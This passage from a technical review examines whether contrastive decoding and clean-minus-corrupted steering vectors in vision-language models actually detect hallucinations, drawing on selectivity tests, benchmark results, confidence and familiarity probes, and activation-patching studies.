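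VCD didn't help on tests without a bias towards "no". With greedy decoding, it lowered LLaVA's perception score on MME from 1,475 to 1,390 and raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

An unrelated method matches VCD's scores on POPE, so POPE can't establish that VCD improves perception. The subtraction could still contain information about errors, because two methods can reach the same score by correcting answers to different questions. Settling this requires comparing the size of VCD's correction on right and wrong answers.

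### The correction on right and wrong answers

Bendre and colleagues made this comparison with LLaVA-1.5 on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. They tested VCD and two variants, instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) and self-introspective decoding (SID). ICD corrupts the prompt instead of the image, for example by telling the model that it is a confused object detector. SID keeps only the visual tokens that receive the least attention in an early layer.

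At each layer, they used the logit lens to compute a margin, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The contrastive shift is

shift = margin in the clean run − margin in the corrupted run.

With α = 1, contrastive decoding adds this shift to the clean margin, so a positive shift pushes the answer towards "Yes". The researchers split the questions that the model answered "Yes" into hallucinations (257 for VCD and 261 for the others) and 3,453 correct answers. A useful correction would push the hallucinations away from "Yes" and leave the correct answers alone.

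| At the output layer | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity (0.5 is chance) | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average shift on hallucinations | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average shift on correct answers | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Hallucinations pushed further towards "Yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |
| AUC for reading object presence from the corrupted run | 0.777 | 0.940 | 0.799 |

Selectivity is the probability that the method pushes a randomly chosen hallucination away from "Yes" more strongly than a randomly chosen correct answer. VCD's selectivity is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55). VCD pushed almost every hallucination further towards "Yes", and a larger α would only have strengthened that push.

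ICD and SID did better than chance, but neither corrected much. ICD's shifts on the two groups differed by only 0.11, while the median margin to overcome was 3.16, or odds of about 24 to 1. SID pushed both groups towards "Yes", but less strongly for the hallucinations.

Bendre and colleagues also discount SID because hallucination status explained under 3% of the variation in its shift. This is weaker evidence against SID than it looks, because only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations, and such a small group can't account for much of the total variation. If the shifts in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, even a selectivity of 0.889 would correspond to only about 16% of the variation.

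They attribute the weak selectivity to cancellation, because a probe could still read the object's presence from the corrupted run. This explanation fits ICD best, since ICD leaves the image intact. For VCD, noise reduced the probe's AUC to 0.777, so the corrupted run lost some information about the object, and that information should remain in the difference.

The reported VCD shift averaged +1.23 over all questions. The 3,710 "Yes" answers averaged about +3.6, so the remaining "No" answers must have averaged about −0.4. On average, then, the subtraction strengthened whichever answer the model had already given. We would expect this if noise removes most of what the model took from the picture, including what it misread.

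The layer readings are harder to interpret. A probe could detect by layer 8 whether the object was present and by layer 12 whether the model would hallucinate, both with AUCs above 0.95. The VCD shift stayed near zero until layer 12, peaked at +17.88 in layer 19 and shrank to +3.32 at the output. Bendre and colleagues acknowledge that a late shift may still reflect this earlier information, because later layers inherit everything that earlier ones add. The logit lens is also less reliable in middle layers, so the height of the peak may mean little.

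### The sensitivity check

A selectivity near 0.5 could also come from an insensitive test. To check this, the researchers built an "oracle" shift that was selective by design. They used a probe to estimate the probability that the object was present, then subtracted one. The resulting shift is close to −1 when the object is probably absent and close to 0 when it is probably present. Its selectivity on the same test was 0.885 to 0.889, so the test can detect a selective correction.

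They then added an increasing amount of a selective component to each method's real shift until the score rose above its original confidence interval. For VCD, this took a component of 0.15, about 1/24 of the average absolute shift of 3.64. The fraction was about 1/9 for ICD and 1/18 for SID. The test should therefore have detected a selective component making up even 5% of VCD's shift.

The single constant that beat all three methods on POPE was tuned on that benchmark. Bendre and colleagues also ran a comparison without this tuning, replacing each method's shift on every question with that method's average shift. VCD's accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48% and SID's from 85.89% to 86.43%, while ICD's fell from 85.04% to 84.93%. Only the variation in shifts between questions could identify errors, and for VCD and SID that variation made the answers less accurate.

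These layer and selectivity results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, first released in 2023, tested on one kind of question. The caption experiments also cover two newer models.

### Captions and random noise

For captions, the main question is whether the subtraction improves on the constraint alone. The table shows the share of captions that contain a hallucinated object. Wherever the constraint applies, it is at its usual setting.

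| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with SID and the constraint | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding was best throughout. The subtraction cancelled part of the constraint's benefit in every case except SID on LLaVA. CHAIR covers only 80 object categories, so these figures exclude other hallucinations, but the same limit applies to every row.

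Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrastive term with random numbers of the same average and spread, keeping the constraint. On LLaVA, the hallucination rate was 51.4% when random numbers replaced VCD's term, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself. It was 51.5% when they replaced SID's term, compared with 51.8% for SID. The paper specifies a new draw at each step but not whether each candidate word gets its own. If all words shared a single draw, the random numbers would change nothing, and the test would measure only the constraint's effect. Either way, VCD's real differences produced more hallucination than random numbers, which contain no information about the image.

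They also checked whether the contrastive term raised or lowered the logits of object words. Among the ten likeliest words at each step, it usually moved real and hallucinated objects in the same direction. They take this as evidence that the term can't distinguish the two. But the choice between two words depends on the difference between their logits, which can change even when both move in the same direction. SID shifted this difference in favour of real objects in all three models, by an average of 0.70, 0.34 and 0.66. For VCD, the average shifts were 0.05, −0.08 and −0.01. These averages pool words from different steps and images, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that SID's subtraction contains some information about objects and VCD's almost none.

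### CONCOR: true and false objects side by side

A benchmark from November 2026 measures this difference directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, asked multiple-choice questions about 2,000 COCO images. Each question offers one visible object and four absent ones, including an object that often appears alongside the picture's contents and one that hardly ever does. For each question they computed

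grounding margin = gap of the true object − average gap of the false objects.

They took the logits before applying the plausibility constraint and averaged over five orders of the options. A general push towards "yes" can't affect this measure, because "yes" isn't one of the options. They also tested AvisC, a method whose corrupted run keeps the visual tokens with unusually high attention and sets the others to zero.

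| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | Sampling | VCD | ICD | SID | AvisC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average grounding margin | – | −0.029 | 0.393 | 1.279 | 3.254 |
| Questions with a positive margin | – | 41.6% | 93.6% | 74.7% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy, α = 1 | 71.1% | 69.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy, α = 3 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 83.2% | 77.2% | 87.2% |

This confirms VCD's negative result on a different kind of question. Its subtraction corrected 62 wrong answers but made 100 correct ones wrong. Its average margins were also negative in smaller tests on two other image collections. With the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, the margin became slightly positive (0.178), but accuracy still fell, from 87.2% to 85.1%.

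For the other methods, CONCOR disputes the broader claim that contrastive decoding carries no signal about hallucination. ICD and SID were also the two methods that scored above chance in the selectivity test. They may distinguish objects, but too weakly, or with too much bias towards one answer, to help with yes/no questions. But ICD's advantage doesn't hold for every model. With the larger InstructBLIP, its margin was positive on only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

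A positive margin doesn't necessarily mean that the subtraction detects errors. Suppose the clean logits are 2 for the true object and 1 for a false one, and the corrupted run gives both 0. The grounding margin is 1, and the subtraction raises the true object's lead from 1 to 2. Sampling between the two would then pick the true object 88% of the time instead of 73%. But the true object was already the most likely answer, so greedy decoding would have chosen it without the subtraction. A method that only raised the probability of the model's top answer would produce positive margins wherever the model was already right, which for LLaVA was most of the time.

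Chen and colleagues measured accuracy with sampling and list no greedy baseline in their main results, so it isn't clear how many of the corrected answers greedy decoding would also have corrected. Their POPE results suggest that the number could be large. With AvisC, the model found 76.0% of present objects, up from 74.4% with sampling alone, and reported 7.0% of absent ones, down from 8.1%. Chen and colleagues treat this as genuine suppression of hallucination, but in the experiments by Bendre and colleagues, the same model did better on both measures with plain greedy decoding, finding 76.7% of present objects and reporting 5.7% of absent ones.

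Larger margins also did not reliably lead to better descriptions. On AMBER, a benchmark that includes free-form descriptions, 46.4% of LLaVA's responses contained a hallucination. SID reduced this to 39.0% and ICD to 40.2%, VCD left it unchanged, and AvisC, which had by far the largest margin, raised it to 48.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute part of AvisC's problem to the text it had already written, because the ordinary model hallucinated more when it continued from AvisC's opening words than from its own.

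### Defences and repairs

Researchers who still use contrastive decoding have mostly tried to improve it rather than rebut these results. *CRoPS* (2026) argues that one corrupted run can't capture every source of hallucination, so it subtracts several. This could help if the runs fail in different ways, but each subtraction still has to favour the right answer over the wrong one.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* that the difference is a practical detector. Their corrupted run replaces the image features with zeros. For each word in a caption, they compute how much the image raises the word's log-probability, and treat a small increase as a sign of possible hallucination. On 50 COCO images, this predicted hallucinated words with an AUC of 0.588, compared with 0.380 for entropy (a measure of the model's uncertainty) and 0.401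 for confidence.

These data don't show that the contrast detects errors better than confidence does. An AUC below 0.5 means that a signal predicts in the wrong direction. Reversing the sign turns 0.380 into 0.620 and 0.401 into 0.599, and both would then beat the contrast, though a sign chosen after seeing the results would need confirmation on new images. Zhao and colleagues describe their score as a diagnostic heuristic and report mixed results across benchmarks.

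The strongest evidence for VCD comes from a task where a bias towards "yes" can't help. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked five models to name the dish in 2,424 photographs, using greedy decoding. VCD raised the accuracy of LLaVA-Mistral from 33.9% to 38.2% and that of Qwen3-VL from 53.9% to 57.0%. Two other models improved less, and Qwen2.5-VL fell from 30.4% to 28.3%. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, all five models scored lower with VCD. So the subtraction can sometimes help models distinguish similar-looking things, but the benefit depends on the task and the model.

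In the same experiments, VCD declined to answer only three times across nine models and 21,816 answers about dishes. Telling the model to answer "UNKNOWN" when unsure helped less than it should have, because the instruction often raised the score of "UNKNOWN" more in the noisy run than in the clean one. Subtracting the noisy run then removed some of the model's justified caution. In this respect, the noisy run contains useful information about uncertainty, but contrastive decoding counts it against answering "UNKNOWN".

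Zhang and colleagues repair this by keeping the instruction out of the subtraction:

new logit = clean logit with the instruction + α × (clean logit without it − noisy logit without it).

The score counts correct answers plus justified refusals. The repaired method scored 0.7 to 3.6 points higher than the same instruction without contrast on four models, and 2.4 points lower on the fifth. The gains come from the contrast itself, but they are small and don't show that it detects individual errors.

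### From output scores to steering vectors

The negative result for VCD carries over most directly to steering in the last layers. Let u be the unembedding weights for "Yes" minus those for "No". If we ignore normalisation, adding a fixed vector v to the final activation h changes the margin to

u · (h + λv) = u · h + λ(u · v).

The last term is the same for every question, so on yes/no questions a fixed vector at the final layer is exactly the constant that Bendre and colleagues tested. It can only move the threshold between "yes" and "no". DMAS comes close to this case in LLaVA-1.5, because it mostly steers attention heads near the output.

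A fixed vector added in an earlier layer can have different effects on different pictures, because later layers process it together with the rest of the activation. It might make later attention heads draw more information from the image, which would help when the image contains the right answer. ICT steers some heads in early layers, so the failure of VCD doesn't rule out this effect for ICT.

The selectivity test also examines only one component of the difference vector. If d is the difference between the final activations, the contrastive shift is u · d, where u is the direction that distinguishes "Yes" from "No". But d has thousands of dimensions and could carry information about the object in other directions. The readings at earlier layers have the same limit because they use the same two words. Training a probe on d could reveal that information if it exists, but averaging over many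 pictures would still remove most of what is specific to any one of them.

The results for ICD and SID carry over less directly to the steering methods described earlier, which don't use those corruptions. ICT and DMAS both add noise to images, as VCD does, and noise was the corruption with the weakest signal. Researchers could run the selectivity test on a steered model by comparing how far the vector moves hallucinations and correct answers. A vector that improved perception should move the two groups differently, while one that only changed the threshold would move them about equally.

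## Does the vector carry confidence or a sign of unfamiliar input?

Noise often makes a model less confident and its input less familiar, so a clean-minus-noisy vector could carry either property. But a model can have low confidence on an ordinary input, such as a plainly worded question about an obscure battle, and high confidence on a strange one. The jet classifier, for example, confidently chose one class when it received noise. Evidence that a vector carries one property is therefore not evidence that it carries the other.

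### How activations encode confidence

The most detailed evidence on confidence comes from text. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) trivia questions with its own earlier answers, and had it rate each answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They took 25 correct answers with the highest ratings and 25 with the lowest, and subtracted the low group's average activation from the high group's. Adding this vector raised the model's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them.

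The effect was strong at the line break directly after the answer, peaking in layers 21 to 25 of 62, and at the colon just before the rating, peaking in layers 30 to 35. There was no effect at the token directly after the line break. The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as the answer ends, before it reaches the request for a rating, and to retrieve that assessment later.

Another of their experiments is closer to a difference vector because it corrupts the input. They replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. Restoring the clean activation at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, but restoring it one token later recovered nothing. Patching adds the whole clean-minus-corrupted difference d, so d at the line break must have contained something that raises confidence,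 which could have been confidence itself or just the content of the answer.

To separate confidence from unfamiliarity, Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions. In a cross-confidence swap, a question with a high rating received the line-break activation from a question with a low rating, or the reverse. In a same-confidence swap, the two questions had similar ratings, so any effect had to come from inserting another question's content. They used 400 recipients for each kind of swap and matched donors to recipients by length. Cross-confidence swaps moved ratings further towards the donor's level than same-confidence swaps did, with a peak at layer 26. The activation therefore carries a confidence component that transfers between questions, and a mean difference vector would keep it.

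However, confidence can mean either how highly a model rates an answer or how probable the answer's words were. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and the line-break activations explained another 38%. The two kinds of confidence are thus largely distinct, and corruption could change either.

The token position matters for image vectors. Steering Gemma at the last token before the answer didn't change its ratings, but steering at the last token of the answer did. ICT and DMAS both take their vectors from the end of a text that already names one or more objects, which is closer to the end of an answer. The activation at "dog" might encode that the word fits the picture when the photograph is sharp, and that it might not fit when the photograph is noisy. This is only an analogy, because the Gemma experiments involved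 no images and used the residual stream instead of single attention heads.

### Confidence on damaged and ambiguous images

A corruption vector can carry confidence only if the corruption changes the model's confidence, and sometimes it hardly does. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed two small models 100 food photographs with six kinds of damage and asked them to choose the dish from four options. The most severe darkening, which cut brightness to 15% and added Gaussian noise, reduced Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would give. The model's stated confidence fell by only 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average probability of its answer tokens fell by 0.057. A clean-minus-dark vector from this model would reflect a large loss of perception and very little change in confidence.

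The other model, SmolVLM, also failed in the dark, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 42%. For milder damage, Ferdous reports that Qwen2-VL's token probabilities separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly, with AUCs mostly above 0.9. But those figures rest on very few errors, and Qwen2-VL made only one on the clean photographs.

Stated confidence can respond more strongly in other models. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) tested three large proprietary models from 2023 and 2024 and gives an example in which Claude 3 Opus became less confident as blur increased, although it remained too confident. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that a model can also keep its answer while the probability behind it falls. Researchers therefore have to measure the change in confidence in each pair to know whether their vector could contain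 confidence.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, studied undamaged images that are ambiguous, on which models can be confidently wrong. In one example, a model calls a bag a "pouch" every time it answers. To measure how definite the model's reading of an image was, they applied the logit lens to each visual token at the last layer and averaged the entropy of the resulting word probabilities:

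H = (1/n) × [H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ], where Hᵢ = −Σ p log p for visual token i.

A low value means that most visual tokens point to only a few words. Ta and colleagues computed it on the original images and used it to divide Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers into two groups. Repeated sampling produced varied answers when the visual tokens had high entropy, but much the same wrong answer when they had low entropy. After the researchers slightly altered the images, answers in the low-entropy group also varied, for example "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

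If the alteration lowers confidence in "pouch", then subtracting the altered run captures confidence that the model should not have had in the first place. Adding the vector back would make the model surer of its mistake. But varied answers across altered images don't show that confidence fell in any one run, because

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy for each image + disagreement between images.

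Suppose a model sees three altered copies of an image and favors a different answer for each, giving it a probability of 90% and the other two answers 5% each. The entropy for each copy is 0.57 bits, but the pooled answers are evenly split, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The model is confident on every copy, but its top answer changes. A difference vector from such images might carry almost no information about confidence, despite the large rise in pooled entropy.

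Ta and colleagues also found that rewording a question moved the joint representation of image and text further than altering the image did (average cosine distance 0.056 versus 0.012). Their image alterations were small, so the comparison may not hold for heavy noise. Even so, the changing object lists in DMAS could themselves move the representation.

### What unfamiliar input does to a network

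Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, challenged the common view that networks behave erratically on unfamiliar input. Across eight image and text datasets, outputs moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. The constant was usually close to the best output a network could give without seeing the input:

f* = the constant f with the lowest average training loss.

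For a classifier, f* is the frequency of each label in the training data. In another example from Kang and colleagues, a network predicts the reward for naming each of ten classes, which is 1 for the right class and −4 for a wrong one, and it can abstain for a reward of 0. Without the picture, the average reward for naming a class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is best. As Kang and colleagues added noise to the pictures, the network's predictions approached these values and it abstained more often.

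They traced the drift to the size of the activations. The weights in later layers respond mainly to the directions in which activations for training inputs lie. Activations for unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside those directions, so they shrink as they pass through the layers, and the network's fixed bias terms come to dominate the output.

Shrinkage alone would produce a difference vector. If the corrupted activation were just the clean one multiplied by some s below 1, then

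d = h(x) − s × h(x) = (1 − s) × h(x),

and the average over many images would be (1 − s) times the mean clean activation. Steering with it would add nothing specific to a particular picture.

But unfamiliar input doesn't always shrink activations. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blur shrank the activations and moved the estimates towards the constant. Impulse noise, which speckles the image, enlarged the activations and raised the estimated ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the noise acted as false content as well as a sign of unfamiliarity. Images altered specifically to fool a digit classifier also enlarged its activations. All these networks were small by current standards and trained for a single task, so the results only suggest what might happen in a vision-language model.

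Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, that a language model's default output depends on its training. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the answers to unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, and the model's answers to new questions approached the same mix as the questions became less familiar. On open trivia questions, training the model to answer unfamiliar ones with "I don't know" made it say so more often when new questions were unfamiliar. When the training data had the same number of "I don't know" labels but assigned them regardless of familiarity, the model's use of the phrase did not depend on how familiar a question was.

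A vector that points away from unfamiliar input may therefore also point away from a particular trained response, such as a refusal, a guess or the letter B. But the experiment doesn't fully separate unfamiliarity from confidence, because the researchers ranked questions by how poorly the pretrained model answered them, and a model is likely to have low confidence on those questions too.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) offers a more specific candidate for a familiarity direction. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components, only a few of them active at once, and found directions that indicate whether a language model recognises a named entity. Steering along these directions could make a chat model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about ones it didn't. Noise on "The Space Needle" in causal tracing might disrupt this recognition as well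 as the building's identity. But recognition alone can't explain every recovery, because Lu and colleagues found that a difference vector from another fact did not help.

*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) tested a navigation model that sometimes writes out its reasoning before it moves. Switching to a lower camera with a fisheye lens reduced the share of decisions with written reasoning from 12% to 3%. The researchers then added the mean difference between activations for reasoning and for acting directly. At a strength of 1, this vector raised the share to 55%, while random vectors left it at 3% or less. The vector reversed the drop in written reasoning even though the images were still unfamiliar. It did not return the model to its normal state, since 55% is far above the ordinary rate.

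Severe corruption also removes content. In *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a linear probe identified the type of scene from the output of the adapter that links the image encoder to the language model. Its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 57.6% at the highest level of corruption, where always choosing the most common type would score 30.4%. A difference vector taken from these outputs would probably capture lost content as well as unfamiliarity. But unfamiliarity alone can also lower the accuracy of a probe trained on clean images, if corruption shifts all the activations in one direction and moves them across the probe's boundaries while the scene types remain distinct.

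### Interventions that leave the natural range

Steering against unfamiliarity can create unfamiliar activations. The noise vector in the earlier worked example contained 6 units of familiarity. Adding it to a noisy image's activation brings familiarity back to the ordinary level, but adding it to a clean image's activation pushes familiarity 6 units above that level, where there may be no natural activations.

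Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that patching has a similar problem. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius r around zero. Combining the first number of (r, 0) with the second number of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre. They also measured activations in real models under three kinds of intervention, including adding a mean difference vector. In each case, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

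Such a departure can be harmless, for example when it lies along a direction that doesn't affect the next layer's output. Grant and colleagues call one "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs, or causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts.

They illustrate a silent pathway with a tiny network. Its activations have four numbers, h₁ to h₄, which feed three units:

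- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the units add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations, and the difference between the class averages is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
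| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus v: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding v changes the answer from B to A for both B activations. In the first case, however, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is zero for every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the answers would think the network had produced A in the usual way.

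Grant and colleagues then extend the network with a class C that depends on a context value. With natural activations, the network outputs C only if that value exceeds 1.25. After v is added to the first B activation, any value above 0.75 is enough. Tests that use only context values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

Whether such a departure matters depends on the claim. An engineer who wants fewer hallucinations may accept an unusual mechanism if the steered model performs well in broad testing. The claim that v is the direction the model itself uses to represent perception is harder to defend, because the model may never use that mechanism when it processes an image.

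Grant and colleagues partly remedy this by penalising a learned intervention for moving activations away from the average of natural ones with the intended properties. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the departure without lowering the intervention's accuracy. They caution that a smaller departure doesn't rule out hidden pathways. An average of natural activations can also behave unnaturally, as it does in their tiny network. The average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), for which all three units are zero, so the network assigns it to B.

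### What a range check can establish

Some interventions change activations only slightly. Kumaran and colleagues compared the cosine similarity and length of edited activations with the originals, and judged the differences against the variation between ordinary questions. The table gives their results at the line break in layer 25.

| Comparison | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, middle 90% of pairs | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
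| Steering at strength 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Steering at strength 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Run with a corrupted answer | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Activation replaced by an average | 0.999 | 0.995 |

They describe all the shifts as well within the natural range, which is true of the lengths but not of the cosines at strength 5. A cosine of 0.992 means an angle of about 7.3 degrees, roughly twice the 3.6 degrees for a cosine of 0.998.

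The check rules out a gross distortion, but the control position is more informative. Shifts of similar size there, one token later, had no effect on the ratings, so a disturbance of that size does not change confidence at every position.

The row for the corrupted answer shows the check's main weakness. Corruption lowered the model's rating to the bottom of the scale, yet the activation had a cosine of 0.999 with the clean one. Activations at this position evidently share a large component, which keeps every cosine close to 1. The difference between a confident answer and a hopeless one is small by comparison, and so is any difference between a natural activation and an unnatural one.

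The tiny network can demonstrate this if we append a fifth number, 100, to every activation and have all three units ignore it. The first B activation then has a cosine of 0.99996 with its edited version, and their lengths are almost identical. Two natural activations can have a lower cosine, 0.9999, so the edit passes the check even though it activates unit 3.

A stricter check would measure distance relative to the natural variation in each direction. With μ as the average natural activation and Σ as the matrix of variances and covariances, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

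D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

If natural activations have a standard deviation of 5 along one axis and 0.1 along another, moving 1 unit is a shift of 0.2 standard deviations along the first and 10 along the second. Subtracting μ also removes the common component. But the average of the two A activations would still pass this measure because it sits at the centre of its class, so Grant and colleagues suggest also checking which units an intervention switches on.

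Kumaran and colleagues' measurements cover steering, patching and replacement by an average, but not the swaps. A swapped activation is natural on its own, since the model produced it for a real question, but it may not be natural in combination with the rest of another prompt. Same-confidence swaps control for this better than a cosine would, because they create the same kind of mismatch without changing the confidence level.

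### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared a corruption vector directly with a confidence direction or a familiarity direction. The comparison would need three vectors from the same site in the same model:

- v, the average difference between clean and noisy images
- c, the average difference between undamaged images on which the model is sure and those on which it is unsure, matched for the answer given and whether it was right
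- n, the average difference between ordinary photographs and unusual but undamaged images, such as drawings or fisheye views, matched for confidence and content

The vector n must come from different images than v. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* describes a probe that learns, layer by layer, to tell clean activations from corrupted ones. The probe could show where in the network corruption becomes detectable. But it could rely on the lost content or the drop in confidence, so its direction would not isolate unfamiliarity.

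The cosine of v with c and its cosine with n are not enough by themselves, because c and n may overlap. If v has cosines a and b with them, and they have a cosine of ρ with each other, the share of v's squared length that the two explain together is

(a² + b² − 2abρ) / (1 − ρ²).

With a = b = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, the share is 48%. Adding the two squared cosines would give 72%, because it counts the overlap twice. The remaining 52% could contain perception, but also grain, answer bias or anything else the noise changed.

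In a model whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has an absolute value of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 would clearly exceed chance but explain only 1% of the vector's squared length. Estimating each vector twice, from separate halves of the images, would show how high a cosine is possible given the noise in the estimates.

Braun measures the cosine between each pair's difference and the average vector, to see how well one vector represents all the pairs. As another test of whether the vector carries confidence, researchers could compare these cosines with the fall in confidence in each pair. Severely darkened photographs would be useful because they can destroy a model's accuracy while barely changing its confidence. If pairs with no fall in confidence match the average vector as well as the others do, the vector probably doesn't mainly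 carry confidence. If the match improves as confidence falls further, the vector may carry confidence, but it may also reflect the amount of visible detail. To separate these explanations, the comparison should use pairs with the same type and level of damage, as *Spontaneous Context Restoration* does when it tests whether a probe can predict a model's recovery from corrupted text.

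## Does a different corruption of the same image give the same result?

To make a "perception" vector, a researcher can gray, blur or speckle a photograph, or replace it with another. If the vector captured perception alone, the choice of corruption would matter little. Vankadaru and DuTell came closest to testing this when they patched activations from several kinds of altered copies into runs on the same clean images.

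### Gray, blurred and noisy copies

They used pictures that contradict expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where a model expects a parrot. They kept a picture only if the model gave the expected answer when it saw no image. Their measure is the margin:

margin = logit("eagle") − logit("parrot")

A positive margin means that the model favours the picture, and a negative one that it favours its language prior.

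Graying a picture usually lowers the margin. To find where the lost evidence sits, Vankadaru and DuTell ran the model on the clean image and overwrote its activations with those from the gray copy, at chosen positions and in one of eight bands of layers. They then computed

share reproduced = (margin_clean − margin_patched) / (margin_clean − margin_gray).

This is the recovery score in reverse, because each patch subtracts the pair's difference vector from the clean run. It measures how much of the vector's effect passes through the chosen positions.

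In LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, overwriting the image positions at layer 8 reproduced at least 99% of the drop, and overwriting the answer position reproduced almost none. At layer 20 the two were nearly equal, at 45% and 44%. At layer 31 overwriting the answer position reproduced 98% of the drop, and overwriting the image positions reproduced none. The two curves must cross at some layer because the picture enters at the image positions and the model produces its answer at the answer position, so only the depth of the crossing is informative. With gray copies, the curves crossed between 53% and 74% of the way through the layers in all eleven models.

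Vankadaru and DuTell then repeated the patching with blurred copies on nine models and with noisy copies on four. On eight models, they also used a different image of the same scene, one that agrees with expectation. The table gives the depth of the crossing as a percentage of the layers.

| Model | Gray | Blur | Noise | Another image of the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 53 | 47 | – | 72 |
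| InstructBLIP (7B) | 55 | 51 | – | 59 |
| Idefics2 | 57 | 48 | 50 | 70 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 58 | 56 | – | 65 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 59 | 53 | – | 69 |
| LFM2-VL | 66 | 60 | 63 | 73 |
| Emu3 | 68 | 65 | – | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 73 | 71 | 71 | – |
| Fuyu | 74 | 73 | 71 | 79 |

With every corruption, the evidence moves from the image positions to the answer position around or after the middle of the network, but the exact depth varies. The move came earlier with blur than with gray on all nine models, by 1 to 9 percentage points, and on five of them the difference was larger than sampling error could explain. It also came earlier with noise than with gray on all four models tested with noise. Blur and noise remove detail but keep colour, while graying does the opposite, so Vankadaru and DuTell suggest that colour may reach the answer position slightly later than shape, though they did not test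 this.

The crossing came 4 to 19 points later with another image of the scene than with a gray copy. The order of the models also changed. Llama 3.2 Vision had the earliest crossing of the eight with gray copies but the fifth earliest with the other image. However, the two corruptions were tested on different datasets, so some of the shift could come from the prompts. The model completes a statement in the dataset with gray copies and answers a question in ViLP, the dataset with paired images.

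How much of the effect passed through the text also depended on the corruption. In Idefics2, overwriting the question's positions reproduced at most 24% of the effect with gray copies and 53% with the other image. In LFM2-VL, the corresponding figures were 40% and 27%.

These shifts affect where a researcher should take a difference vector. In Llama 3.2 Vision, patching the answer position in the band that starts 62% of the way through the model reproduced 57% of the effect of graying, but only 30% of the effect of the other image. A vector taken there would hold more of the relevant evidence for graying than for the other image. The experiments compare only where the differences act. Two corruptions with the same crossing depth could still produce vectors that point in different directions.

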